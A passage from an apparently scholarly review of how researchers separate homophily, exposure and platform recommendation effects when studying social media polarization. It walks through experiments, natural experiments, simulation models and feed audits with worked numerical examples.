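| 30% | 1 | 30% | 50% |
| 10% | 3.86 | 30% | 79% |

If the feed shows both camps equally, the segregation in replies comes entirely from users' homophily, and the feed does not need to change to expose them to the other side. If 30 percent of the posts shown cross camps, the segregation comes entirely from exposure. If only 10 percent do, exposure is so one-sided that users' tendency to argue with the other camp hides much of its effect. An auditor who has only the replies cannot tell whether an even feed would raise cross-camp replies by 0, 20 or 49 percentage points.

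Even knowing the exposure would not settle whether the platform was responsible for it, since users may have chosen to follow only one side.

A polarization score does not help to distinguish these worlds. Suppose the two camps hold opinions of −1 and +1 in all three, so the variance is 1. If users already held these opinions when they joined, the variance would also be 1 with a chronological feed, and the effect of ranking would be 0. If the feed drove them apart from −0.5 and +0.5, the variance with a chronological feed would be 0.25, and the effect of ranking would be 0.75. Either history is compatible with any row of the table.

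### Preference, contagion or exposure?

Researchers often compare a segregated network with a randomly reshuffled version of it. In *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, Luan, Ancona and colleagues (2026) did this with replies on Reddit and Twitter and with follows on Twitter. The people a user replied to or followed had a narrower range of opinions than in the reshuffled networks. Luan and colleagues interpret this as support for "bounded confidence", the idea that people engage only with opinions within a certain distance of their own.

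The test shows that the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but a feed that rarely shows distant opinions would also produce a narrow range. All three worlds in the table would pass such a test, including the one whose users prefer to answer opponents. The results show that interaction is segregated, but calling this homophily assumes that users' preferences caused it.

The analysis of Brazil's impeachment tweets has the same problem. Balsamo and colleagues read the mutual information between the opinions users receive and express as a sign of social contagion, but homophily and feed ranking can raise it just as influence can, and it has the same value in all three worlds above.

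Balsamo and colleagues compared the opinions users expressed and received within the same week, so the order of events is also unclear. Someone who tweets against the impeachment on Monday and receives supportive replies on Friday adds to the association, although the replies cannot have caused the tweet. The result is compatible with contagion but does not measure how much took place.

### Comparing four platforms

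Comparing platforms with different feeds might isolate the effect of the feed, even if a single platform's records cannot. In *The echo chamber effect on social media*, Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2021) compared Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab, a lightly moderated platform similar to Twitter. They analysed more than 100 million pieces of content and interactions from over a million active users.

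On Facebook and Twitter, users' leanings closely matched the average leaning of the people they were linked to, and the network contained communities on both sides. Reddit had a single left-leaning community, and Gab had a single right-leaning one. Cinelli and colleagues conclude that platforms organized around social networks and feed algorithms, such as Facebook and Twitter, favour echo chambers, and they contrast these with Reddit, whose users can adjust the feed algorithm.

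The main comparison, however, varies much more than the feed:

| Platform | Topic | Period | Two users are linked if | Users with a known leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Abortion | Users active in one week of June 2016 | One follows the other | 95% |
| Facebook | Vaccines | Seven years from January 2010 | Both commented on the same post | 100% |
| Reddit | Politics | One year from January 2017 | One replied to the other | 15% |
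| Gab | All topics | One year from November 2017 | Both commented on the same post | 13% |

How a study defines a link could matter a good deal. On Facebook, Cinelli and colleagues inferred users' leanings from the pages whose posts they liked. People who like an anti-vaccine page probably comment there too, so the study links them even if they never read each other's comments. A reply on Reddit links two people directly and may well be an objection.

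The Twitter result is especially weak evidence about feed ranking because it comes from the follow network. Twitter had made the ranked timeline its default only about three months before the sampled week, so most of the follows presumably predated the change, though account recommendation may have influenced them.

Because different topics could explain the contrast, Cinelli and colleagues also compared news consumption on Facebook and Reddit, using the same ratings of news outlets for both. Facebook was again more segregated. This makes topic a less likely explanation, but the periods, the definitions of a link and the users still differed. The study covers a very large number of posts but only four platforms, so any other feature that separates Facebook and Twitter from Reddit and Gab could explain the result equally well.

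One obvious possible cause is who joins each platform. Suppose 1,000 left-wing and 1,000 right-wing users share a platform and talk mostly to their own side. An analyst would find two opposed communities. If all the right-wing users then leave for a platform of their own, each platform contains a single community, like Reddit and Gab in the study. Neither platform seems divided, although the two sides no longer talk to each other. Cinelli and colleagues acknowledge that on Reddit and Gab they may have been looking inside a single echo chamber.

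Later work by four of the same five researchers makes this explanation more plausible. In *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem*, Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues (2026) examined links to news outlets on six platforms around the 2020 and 2024 US presidential elections. On Twitter, the share of these links to left and centre-left outlets fell from 64 to 44 percent. Users of Bluesky, a newer rival, leaned strongly left in 2024. The combined leanings of Twitter and Bluesky users in 2024 looked much like those of Twitter users in 2020.

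Di Martino and colleagues use the term "platform sorting" to describe how people increasingly choose platforms that suit their politics. They compare the populations of Twitter and Bluesky qualitatively and do not trace individuals from one platform to the other. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, used nationally representative American surveys and found that posting on Twitter/X had swung nearly 50 percentage points from Democrats towards Republicans.

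Differences in who uses a platform complicate comparisons over time as well as between platforms. "Twitter users" in 2020 and 2024, for example, were politically different groups. Adjusting for the difference is not always right. If users left because they disliked what the feed had started to show them, their departure is one of the feed's effects.

### Checking the estimates against experiments

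These problems would matter little if they caused only small errors. Facebook's experiments offer a rare chance to measure those errors, because researchers can estimate the same effect with and without randomization.

Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, measured how much more likely users are to share a link when they see a friend share it. For a small random sample of user-link pairs, Facebook withheld the friend's post from the user's feed. Users shared the link 0.130 percent of the time when they saw the post and 0.019 percent of the time when it was withheld, presumably after finding the link elsewhere. Seeing the post therefore made users 6.8 times as likely to share the link.

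Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the randomized control group with 677 million ordinary cases in which a user had not seen a friend share the link. A researcher with detailed records but no experiment could make this comparison. Eckles and Bakshy repeated it, adjusting for different sets of user characteristics.

| Method | How many times as likely sharing became | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized experiment | 6.8 | – |
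| No adjustment | 28.5 | 320% |
| Age and gender | about 22 | 231% |
| Age, gender and general Facebook activity | 20.0 | 195% |
| Age, gender and past sharing from the same website | 8.9 | 31% |
| All 3,719 variables, including past sharing from every website | 7.4 | under 10% |

Without adjustment, the estimate was more than four times too high, because users whose friends share links from a newspaper are more likely to read that newspaper themselves and would often have shared the link anyway. Users' past sharing from the same newspaper captures most of this tendency, while age and gender capture very little. Adjusting for the full set of variables removed 97 percent of the error.

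That success depended on unusually good data. Eckles and Bakshy had Facebook's own exposure logs, so they knew which posts each user had seen. Even so, the adjustments failed for websites that few people had shared before the study, because past behaviour gave little information about them. The same could happen with a new political controversy. Sharing a link is also a single recorded act, but few platforms have a comparable record of users' past opinions or of their feelings towards the other party.

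Errors can also be in the other direction. In *Estimating peer effects in networks with peer encouragement designs*, Eckles, Kizilcec and Bakshy (2016) studied how receiving likes and comments changes what people do on Facebook. They randomly varied how prominently the comment box and existing comments appeared under 48.9 million users' posts in friends' feeds. The more prominent versions increased feedback by 0.2 to 1.3 percent. From this increase, they estimated that receiving 10 percent more feedback leads people to write 0.7 percent more posts and give others 1.1 percent more likes and comments.

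Estimates from ordinary records were 317 to 498 percent larger for these behaviours. But for users' comments on their own posts and their likes of the comments they received, the estimates were 36 and 68 percent too low. Observational estimates are therefore not safe upper bounds on peer influence, although some researchers had suggested using them that way. Part of the gap may arise because the two methods average over different users and kinds of feedback.

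Neither experiment measured polarization or compared ranking systems, so the percentages do not apply to those questions. But they do show that confounding on a real platform can be several times as large as the effect being studied.

### What the remedies must assume

The most direct remedy is to adjust for measured characteristics. Shalizi and Thomas show that it is enough to measure either everything that affects the behaviour or everything that affects the ties. A platform seems well placed to do something similar for exposure, since it holds the data its ranking uses. But the method also needs overlap, meaning that users with the same characteristics must sometimes see a post and sometimes not. If the ranking never shows a certain kind of conservative any liberal posts, the records contain no similar conservatives who saw them. An outside researcher also doesn't know what data the ranking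 uses.

Another approach infers the hidden traits from the network itself. If like-minded people cluster together, a user's position in the network should reveal something about that user's traits. Shalizi and McFowland (2016), in *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations*, estimate each user's position and include it in the following model:

opinion next week = α₀ + α₁ × own opinion now + β × sum of friends' opinions now + γ × estimated position + noise

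Here β is the influence of friends. Shalizi and McFowland prove that the method recovers β in large networks if the position captures every trait that affects ties, the network stays fixed during the study, the effects add up as in the equation, and the ties are independent of one another once the positions are known. The proof covers networks made up of distinct communities and networks in which ties become less likely with distance in some hidden space.

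Account recommendation makes some of these conditions hard to believe. When a platform suggests friends of friends, one tie makes another more likely, so ties are not independent. The network also keeps changing. And if the feed helped to determine users' positions in the network, adjusting for those positions may remove part of the feed's effect along with the effect of homophily.

Other versions change parts of the method. Cristali and Veitch replace the positions with numerical summaries of each user's place in the network, which a machine-learning model learns from the network. *Identifying Peer Influence in Therapeutic Communities Adjusting for Latent Homophily* (2022) adds a correction for errors in the estimated positions. Both still depend on being able to infer the traits that matter from the network.

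Data on timing and earlier behaviour can still mislead about the cause. Timing rules out some explanations, because Joey's opinion last week cannot be an effect of Ian's opinion this week. Some studies also control for earlier behaviour, hoping that it captures whatever made the friends similar. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (Ogburn, 2017) shows how both can fail, using the example of Pat and Lee, two students who become friends because injuries have forced both to give up running. Pat gains weight within months and Lee somewhat later. Their weights at the start of the year do not predict these gains, and the delay makes it look as if Pat's weight gain caused Lee's.

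In the vaccination example, controlling for past behaviour reduces the false effect from 38 points to 16. Among people who themselves posted against the campaign last week, 87 percent of those whose friend also posted will do so again, compared with 71 percent of those whose friend did not. The problem is worse with a single snapshot. *Homophily-adjusted social influence estimation* (2024) notes that without the order of events, separating influence from homophily takes strong assumptions.

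The direction of friendships also reveals less about the cause than it first seemed to. In a study of obesity, Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler (2007) reasoned that if Ian names Joey as a friend and Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, while similarity should work equally both ways. Shalizi and Thomas ran 5,000 simulations of 400 people in which similar people tended to become friends but did not influence each other. In about 77 percent of the runs, the named friend's apparent effect on the person naming them was larger than the reverse, as would be expected if there were influence. People in the simulation tended to name friends with middling traits, so the people named differed systematically from the people who named them.

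Ogburn adds that connected people provide less information than the same number of strangers, because their behaviour is partly redundant. If each of 10,000 users has a correlation of 0.1 with 90 others, the sample provides only about as much information for estimating an average as 1,000 independent users would. A study that ignores this will look about three times as precise as it is, even if it has eliminated confounding.

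Researchers can avoid measuring the hidden traits by using an instrument, which is something that changes exposure or behaviour at random, or nearly so, and affects the outcome only through that change. The comment box in the 2016 Facebook experiment is an example. Eckles and colleagues had to assume that it affected users only through the amount of feedback they received, and that there was no interference, meaning that one user's treatment did not affect another's outcome. They also had to assume either that feedback has the same proportional effect on everyone or that the more prominent displays never reduced anyone's feedback. They expected some interference because the users belonged to one large network, but their result for posting held in a check that allowed for it. A change in feed ranking could serve as an instrument for exposure, unless the same update also changed something else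 that might affect users' opinions, such as the rules on political advertising.

*Why am I seeing this?* (2025) tries to infer a recommendation system's influence from interactions alone by comparing how well a model of user behaviour fits the data under different hypothetical recommenders. This can work only if the model restricts how users may behave. If the model lets users be as keen or as reluctant to answer opponents as needed to match the data, every feed in the three-worlds table fits perfectly.

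Shalizi and Thomas recommend a more modest aim for studies of influence, which is to calculate bounds. The same idea works for exposure. Suppose separate evidence showed that users answer opponents between half and twice as readily as allies. If 30 percent of replies cross camps, then between 18 and 46 percent of the posts shown must have come from the other camp. That would rule out both the feed with 10 percent of such posts and the evenly split feed, but it would not show how the posts users saw affected their opinions.

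## How far do platforms decide who meets whom?

A record of who follows whom rarely shows which ties the platform suggested. But sometimes we know the date on which a platform changed how it introduces people. If the network changed abruptly that day, the platform probably caused the shift.

### The day Facebook began suggesting friends

Facebook launched "People You May Know" on 26 March 2008. Malik and Pfeffer (2016), in *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data*, estimated its immediate effect on users in New Orleans. Their data came from public profiles that another team had collected for a different purpose, and included dates for about 615,000 friendships.

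Their method, a regression discontinuity design, looks for a jump at a cutoff. They fitted one curve to the days before the launch and another to the days after it, then measured the gap between the curves on the launch date:

effect at launch = expected new friendships just after 26 March − expected new friendships just before

Steady growth in Facebook's membership would raise both curves without creating a gap between them, so the method needs no control group. It does assume that the earlier trend would have continued smoothly without the launch, and that nothing else affecting friendships changed at the same time.

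Before the launch, an average of 314 new friendships formed each day. The estimated jump was 201 to 319 a day, depending on how many days around the launch were used to fit the curves. At the upper estimate, about half of the friendships formed each day just after the launch would not have formed that day without the feature.

The new friendships also linked people who already had more friends in common. The average new pair shared about 6 friends before the launch and about 10 after it, a rise of 64 percent. Malik and Pfeffer repeated this analysis with every other date as a pretend launch and found a clear jump only on seven consecutive days around the real one.

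Matteo Zignani and colleagues had noticed the same jump in 2014. According to Malik and Pfeffer's summary, about 60 percent of the additional friendships joined people who could have befriended each other at least six months earlier. The feature therefore did more than bring friendships forward by a few days.

The team that collected the profiles did not mention the launch in their paper. A researcher who didn't know about it would have seen people in New Orleans suddenly become twice as sociable and much more likely to befriend friends of friends. Sociologists have long known that people with a mutual friend tend to become friends, and they have good explanations, such as introductions at parties, which would have seemed to fit. Someone who averaged over the whole period would not have noticed the jump and might have taken the result for a general fact about friendship.

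Outsiders can't always find a product launch that explains a jump in a platform's data. Malik and Pfeffer also studied film ratings on Netflix, which rose by about 0.12 points on a five-point scale in March 2004. They suspected that Netflix had changed the wording beside the rating stars, but they found no public record of a change, and the company did not answer their enquiry.

The Facebook estimate applies only to the period around the launch, and its margins of error are probably too narrow because friendships on neighbouring days are related. The data also don't cover politics, and it isn't obvious whether more friendships between friends of friends make a network more politically segregated. Suppose two parties are equally large and 80 percent of everyone's friends support their own party. A random friend of a random friend will then support the user's party 68 percent of the time (0.8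 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). That is more than the 50 percent expected by chance but less than the 80 percent among existing friends, so suggesting random friends of friends would make the user's circle slightly more mixed. In this example, however, two people from the same party have about twice as many mutual friends as two people from different parties. A system that ranks candidates by mutual friends will therefore suggest people from the user's own party more often than random selection would. The political effect depends on the details of the ranking and on which suggestions people accept.

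### Following every suggestion

In *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested the political effect of Twitter's "Who to Follow" recommendations during the 2022 US midterm elections. They created 20 sock-puppet accounts, each of which first followed one candidate in a close Senate race. Half logged in twice a day and followed everyone Twitter suggested. The other half ignored the suggestions and followed accounts that the people they already followed had retweeted, choosing at random but with more weight on the most retweeted. Each account stopped adding people once it followed as many as a typical real follower of the same candidate did. The researchers also examined the accounts followed by 928 real followers of these candidates.

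Duskin and colleagues classified the followed accounts by the political influencers those accounts retweeted. An account counted as left-leaning or right-leaning if at least 80 percent of these retweets were of influencers on that side, and as neutral otherwise.

| Starting point and share measured | Followed Twitter's suggestions | Followed accounts that friends retweeted | Real followers |
|---|---|---|---|
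| Republican candidate, right-leaning follows | 20% | 79% | 43% |
| Democratic candidate, left-leaning follows | 41% | 51% | 47% |

Twitter's suggestions produced less politically uniform networks than friends' retweets did, especially for accounts that started with a Republican. These networks were also less uniform than those of real followers. This suggests that account recommendation doesn't have to lead people into one-sided company.

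The result is weaker evidence that the suggestions brought the two sides together. The 80 percent of follows that were not right-leaning include neutral accounts, such as those that never retweet about politics. Duskin and colleagues report an index of cross-party ties for the accounts that started with a Republican and followed suggestions, but its value is 0.61 only if neutral accounts count as belonging to the other side. Some of the added variety may therefore have been celebrities and sports reporters, although two accounts in this group did end up following more left-leaning than right-leaning people.

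The choice of baseline also matters. People mostly retweet what they agree with, so following whoever one's friends retweet builds an unusually partisan network. Real followers are a more natural comparison, but many of them had probably used "Who to Follow" too, so their networks don't show what people would choose on a platform without suggestions.

Real users also turn down most suggestions, while the automated accounts accepted them all. If 20 percent of Twitter's suggestions were right-leaning accounts, and a Republican user was three times as likely to accept those as others, 43 percent of the resulting follows would be right-leaning, the same share Duskin and colleagues found among real followers. Diverse suggestions and a partisan user can therefore produce the observed network, though a real platform would also adapt its suggestions to what the user had accepted.

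The audit was small, with four or five accounts in each group after Twitter suspended one, and a few early follows could send an account in an unusual direction. The audit also describes Twitter as it was in late 2022.

The networks built from suggestions were denser than those built from retweets, with 18 to 19 percent of the possible links among followed accounts present, compared with 7 to 13 percent in the retweet networks. Researchers sometimes treat such density as a sign of an echo chamber. The suggestions therefore strengthened echo chambers by this measure, although they weakened them when judged by political composition.

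### Experiments on making friends

Platforms could settle some of this by recording which ties they suggested. Aiello and Barbieri (2017), in *Evolution of Ego-networks in Social Media with Link Recommendations*, used such records from Tumblr, a blogging platform. They counted a follow as recommended if it came shortly after Tumblr had displayed that blog as a suggestion. Recommended blogs were more popular than those users found for themselves, and closer to blogs the user already followed. Still, when Aiello and Barbieri matched similar users, those who had seen recommendations followed sets of blogs that differed more from one another than those of users who had not. Matching cannot rule out hidden differences between the groups, and people who follow different blogs do not necessarily have different politics.

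A randomized experiment gives firmer evidence that a platform can affect who becomes friends. In *Displaying Things in Common to Encourage Friendship Formation*, Sun and Taylor (2019) worked with a large social network whose users could browse strangers' profiles. When a user and a stranger shared a city, hometown, workplace, school or interest, the site randomly displayed or hid each shared item. The experiment covered more than 50 million pairs of users.

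Displaying what two people had in common made them between 7.1 and 10.3 percent more likely to become friends if they shared little. The absolute change was tiny because fewer than 1 in 1,000 profile views led to a friendship, but a large platform has a great many profile views. Without the randomization, the correlation between having more in common and becoming friends had the opposite sign, so ordinary records would have misled the researchers about even the direction of the effect.

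The platform changed one line on a profile, without changing who these people were or whom it introduced, and some pairs became friends who otherwise would not have. To a researcher who had their records but didn't know about the experiment, these friendships would look like the users' own choices.

### An accident with email contacts

Neither of these studies measured politics. *Socializing Alone* (Enikolopov, Petrova and colleagues, 2026) did, using a dispute between Facebook and Google. New Facebook users could once import their email contacts and befriend those already on the platform. In November 2010, Google stopped Facebook from importing Gmail contacts. Yahoo and Hotmail users could still import theirs until April 2012, when Facebook removed the option and switched to algorithmic suggestions. For about 17 months, two Gmail users were therefore less likely to find each other on Facebook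 than two Yahoo users.

Gmail's popularity varied across the United States, so the dispute blocked different introductions in different places. In a county where many people used Gmail, the dispute mainly blocked friendships with dissimilar counties if Gmail was also popular there but not in similar counties. This left the county's new users with connections to places more like their own. Where Gmail was instead popular in similar counties but not in dissimilar ones, the dispute had the opposite effect.

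Enikolopov and colleagues measured similarity between counties using twelve characteristics, including income, race, education, ideology and the Republican share of the vote. They call a county's average similarity to the counties it is connected to "online homophily". The term is misleading here because the variation they studied came from a dispute between two companies rather than from users' choice of friends.

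Counties that received a larger push towards similar connections still had more such connections years later. A push one standard deviation larger raised the measure by 0.31 standard deviations in 2016 and by about the same amount in 2020. The total number of connections did not change significantly. As a check, the researchers calculated the same push from Gmail's popularity in the 18 months before the dispute, and it had no significant effect.

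The political results are the opposite of what would be expected from a filter bubble. In counties pushed towards similar connections, fewer survey respondents called themselves strong Democrats or Republicans, and fewer took extreme ideological positions. Neighbours also became less likely to vote for the same party. Enikolopov and colleagues suggest that people spent more time on Facebook and less with those around them, who may have been even more politically alike than their online friends. In line with this, Facebook visits rose by 20 percent for each standard deviation of the push, and visits to bars and restaurants fell by 7 percent.

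The design is clever, but it measures the similarity of counties rather than of friends. A Democrat may befriend a Republican in a similar suburb, and the measure would count this as a connection to someone similar. Calling oneself a strong Democrat is also different from disliking Republicans, so the results don't directly show a fall in affective polarization. The effects are surprisingly large for a change that mostly affected which acquaintances people added. Attributing them to that change also requires assuming that Gmail's popularity affected the outcomes in no other way, which the checks make more plausible but cannot prove.

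The evidence on friendships is stronger than the evidence on partisanship. A dispute over importing contacts ended in 2012 but still affected which parts of the country were connected on Facebook in 2020. A researcher who downloaded the network that year would have had no reason to suspect the dispute's influence.

### Segregation first or polarization first?

Field data rarely show opinions and ties changing together, step by step. Simulations can. Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, simulated 500 agents, each following about 15 others at random. Opinions start out evenly spread between −1 and +1. At every step, an agent sees posts from the accounts it follows and up to 10 recommended posts. It ignores any post whose opinion differs from its own by 0.45 or more, and moves towards the average of the rest:

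new opinion = old opinion + α × average of (opinion in post − old opinion)

Here α is the strength of influence. An agent at 0.1 that sees posts at 0.3, 0.4 and −0.6 ignores the last one. The other two are 0.25 away on average, so the agent moves to 0.225 if α = 0.5 and to about 0.11 if α = 0.05.

With probability *q*, the agent also unfollows one account whose post was too far from its own opinion and follows the author of an acceptable recommended post instead. Finally, it either writes a post stating its own opinion or reposts an acceptable one.

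Zhao and colleagues compared two kinds of recommendation. Link-based recommendation selects posts by authors who share the most connections with the agent, much like "People You May Know". Content-based recommendation selects the posts closest to the agent's opinion.

They measured segregation and polarization separately. Their homophily index, which in fact measures segregation, is

*I*ₕ = (*s* − *s*₀) / (1 − *s*₀)

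where *s* is the average share of an agent's follows whose opinions are within 0.45 of its own, and *s*₀ is the share expected by chance, about 40 percent. If 70 percent of follows are within that distance, the index is 0.5. Their polarization index, *I*ₚ, uses the distances between the opinions of all pairs of agents, whether or not they follow each other. It is 0 when opinions are spread at random and 1 when they form fully separate clusters.

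A third index records the order of events:

*I*𝓌 = ∫ *I*ₕ d*I*ₚ

The index adds up how segregated the network was at each moment when polarization changed. It is 1 if the network is fully segregated before opinions begin to divide and they then divide completely. It is 0 if opinions finish dividing while the network is still mixed. Zhao and colleagues classed runs with an index of 0.6 or higher as ones where segregation came first.

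Under either kind of recommendation, a run ends in consensus or in separate camps whose members follow only their own side. The end states are similar because agents under both systems still ignore distant opinions and unfollow the people who post them. Once every agent follows only people with nearly the same opinion, nothing more changes. Zhao and colleagues calculated that, for a given spread of opinions, the forces on an agent's opinion were almost the same under both systems.

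Which comes first, opinion camps or segregation, depends mainly on whether agents change their opinions faster than they change whom they follow. If influence is strong, camps form before many agents have unfollowed anyone, but if it is weak, agents sort into like-minded company while their opinions are still spread out. When the two processes were about equally strong, content-based recommendation shifted the order towards segregation first.

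The update rule suggests why. Suppose an agent sees six acceptable posts from accounts it follows, all 0.2 to its right. Link-based recommendation might add four more at a similar distance, so the average pull stays at about 0.2. Content-based recommendation adds ten posts that almost exactly match the agent's opinion, and the average pull drops to 0.075. The agent's opinion then shifts at little more than a third of the speed, but the agent can still unfollow people as often as before.

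The pattern isn't universal. When influence was much stronger than unfollowing, content-based recommendation sometimes made polarization come before segregation. Among runs where segregation came first, nearly all ended in consensus if users couldn't repost, but many ended in opposed camps if they could.

The order in which segregation and polarization occur matters for audits because an audit usually takes place partway through, when two populations that could reach the same final state may still look different. In a segregation-first run, an auditor might find separate networks whose opinions had not yet moved far apart and conclude that the recommender was fairly harmless. In a polarization-first run, the same auditor might find opposed camps that still followed each other and conclude that the recommender encouraged contact.

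Zhao and colleagues suggest that polarization came before segregation on Twitter, and cite Duskin and colleagues' audit of "Who to Follow" as evidence. The audit cannot support this, because its accounts had no opinions to polarize and Duskin and colleagues did not measure whether users' opinions divided before or after segregation.

### The same suggestion in different models

Friend-of-friend suggestions are more destructive in a second model from 2026. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (Veider, Jäger and Tang, 2026) uses an adaptive voter model in which each of 100 agents holds one of two opinions. At each step, one agent either copies a random friend's opinion or replaces a friend with someone who shares its own. In one version, the new friend can be anyone who agrees, while in the other, which imitates "People You May Know", the new friend must also be a friend of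 a friend.

When agents could choose anyone as a friend and replaced friends often, the network split into two halves, one for each opinion. Limiting their choice to friends of friends broke it into many small like-minded groups and isolated individuals. It also left the population more evenly divided between the two opinions, whereas free choice more often let one opinion win. The effect was strongest in networks that were already tightly clustered.

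Veider and colleagues call a network polarized if both opinions survive and most neighbours agree. That definition combines polarization with segregation, so their model, unlike that of Zhao and colleagues, cannot show which came first. It also has only two opinions, so opinions cannot become more extreme. Agents choose like-minded friends in both versions of the model, and the supposed algorithm only limits where they can look.

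Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, found instead that suggesting friends of friends made their model network less segregated than it would otherwise have become, while suggesting similar people made it more segregated. In the model, newcomers join a growing network of two communities. They meet some strangers, preferring similar ones, and then some friends of friends. The platform also suggests contacts, and users accept half of the suggestions regardless of community.

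| Model | Which friend-of-friend suggestions users accept | What happens with these suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Those with opinions within 0.45 of their own | Opinions typically divide before the follow network does |
| Veider and colleagues | Only those with the same opinion | The network breaks into many small like-minded groups |
| Zhang and colleagues | Half, regardless of community | The network becomes less segregated |

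The models differ in other ways too, but the acceptance rule probably explains much of the contrast. The suggestions help agents separate when they accept only people who agree with them, but lead them to people who disagree when they accept anybody. This happens for the same reason that friends of friends were more mixed than friends in the two-party example.

A simulation can therefore show that a recommender could produce a particular network under a given set of rules. This is useful against a claim that something cannot happen, such as a network segregating while opinions remain mixed. It cannot show that a real platform's network formed this way, because the result depends on behaviour that the modeller assumed.

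A model that closely matches a real network's structure doesn't establish what produced that structure. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (Koley and Digrajkar, 2025) presents a model tuned to data from Mastodon, a network of independently run servers. The tuned model then matched several structural features of Bluesky to within 4 to 6 percent. In the model, changing the date on which recommendations began changed the network's clustering by about 10 percent with 100 users and 6 percent with 5,000. Koley and Digrajkar describe such percentages as illustrations rather than forecasts.

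### Why holding follows fixed misleads

It is therefore risky to treat the follow network as a record of users' own choices. Some of the platform's effects work through that network, including those of feed ranking, which can also prompt new follows.

Even a log of accepted suggestions would understate the platform's role. Suppose Facebook suggests Ben to Ann, and they become friends. Ann later meets Ben's friend Cara through him, and the two become friends without a suggestion. Their friendship would count as spontaneous in the log, although it would not exist without Facebook's suggestion of Ben. Zhang and colleagues call such friendships mediated ties. In their simulation, these ties accounted for a substantial share of the connections newcomers made through friends of friends, and the share did not fall after the recommendations stopped.

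Comparing users with similar follow networks can mislead researchers, as an invented experiment shows. A platform randomly gives half its users account suggestions and the other half none. In each group, half the users are keen partisans, who build one-sided follow networks with or without suggestions. The others build one-sided networks only if they receive suggestions. Hostility towards the other party starts at 40 points. Being a keen partisan adds 20, and having a one-sided network adds 10.

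| | Keen partisans | Other users | Average hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| With suggestions | 70 (one-sided network) | 50 (one-sided network) | 60 |
| Without suggestions | 70 (one-sided network) | 40 (mixed network) | 55 |

A simple comparison of the two groups correctly shows that suggestions raise average hostility by 5 points. Suppose a researcher instead compares only users with one-sided networks, hoping to hold their company constant. Those with suggestions average 60 and those without average 70, so suggestions seem to *reduce* hostility by 10 points. This comparison undoes the randomization, because suggestions give everybody a one-sided network, whereas only keen partisans have one otherwise.

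Adjusting for partisanship as well would remove this distortion but still give the wrong answer. Keen partisans with one-sided networks score 70 in both groups, so suggestions would appear to have no effect. The researcher would blame the harm done by one-sided networks on the users who have them, even though half of those users in the first group got their networks from the platform.

Holding users' follows fixed is valid for narrower questions, such as how reordering posts would affect people who keep following the same accounts, but it cannot measure the platform's total effect.

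To estimate the total effect, an experiment should let users follow and unfollow freely and treat those changes as outcomes. Researchers can safely adjust for the accounts users followed before the experiment, because the treatment cannot have affected them. But earlier versions of the platform helped build existing users' networks. Starting the experiment when people sign up would avoid much of this problem, and researchers could learn a lot fairly quickly. Aiello and Barbieri found that a typical user's network takes its basic shape within the first month and the first 50 to 100 follows.

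## What can audits of a feed's content establish?

Records of replies don't show which posts users saw, so an exposure audit records the feed itself. If the audit also records a baseline feed for the same user at about the same time, differences between users can't explain the difference between the two feeds.

### Recording the feed

Researchers can create sock-puppet accounts, decide what these accounts follow and click on, and save the posts the platform shows them. This lets researchers study kinds of users who rarely volunteer for research. But the accounts behave only as researchers imagine such users would, and platforms suspend the ones they detect.

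In some audits, volunteers install a browser extension that saves the posts at the top of their ranked feed, while researchers collect the newest posts from the accounts the volunteers follow. The volunteers' histories are real, but people who agree to install such software may be unusual, and the extension doesn't record what they read on their phones.

Researchers can use the platform's own data to trace a post from when a friend shares it, to when it appears on a user's screen, to when the user clicks on it. These data cover millions of people, but outsiders usually need the company's cooperation to use them.

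Some audits have to construct a baseline. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* compares the videos TikTok recommended to bots with a statistical prediction of what it would recommend based only on measures such as views, likes and comments. If one party's videos attract more likes, the baseline also leans towards that party, so the audit measures only the skew that popularity doesn't explain.

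### The amplification ratio

Auditors often express the difference between two feeds as an amplification ratio:

amplification = (share of the ranked feed / share of the baseline feed − 1) × 100%

An audit has to state how it averages amplification across users. Suppose 2 of every 100 posts in Ann's chronological feed are hostile, and 6 of every 100 in her ranked feed, while Ben has 20 in both. The average number of hostile posts per 100 rises from 11 to 13, so the ranking amplifies them by 18 percent. But if the audit calculates each user's increase first, it gets 200 percent for Ann and 0 percent for Ben, which average to 100 percent.

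Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) averaged the rates first in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, just after the US presidential election. The accounts represented 14 invented people, each with a political outlook and demographic traits drawn from survey and census data. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to simulate how each person would respond to each post: like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Every account used both the ranked "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed.

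The table gives the results. Figures in brackets are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | (−6.1%) | (−1.4%) | −17.0% |
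| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | (−4.0%) |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

The ranked feed increased toxic posts by the largest proportion, but they were rare to begin with, so it added only about 1.5 per 100 posts, compared with more than 5 political posts per 100. "Polarizing" describes posts that set groups against each other in a moral conflict, regardless of their effect on readers.

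The results fit the filter bubble hypothesis for right-leaning accounts, whose ranked feeds contained more posts from their own side and fewer from the other, but not for left-leaning accounts, which saw more posts from the other side.

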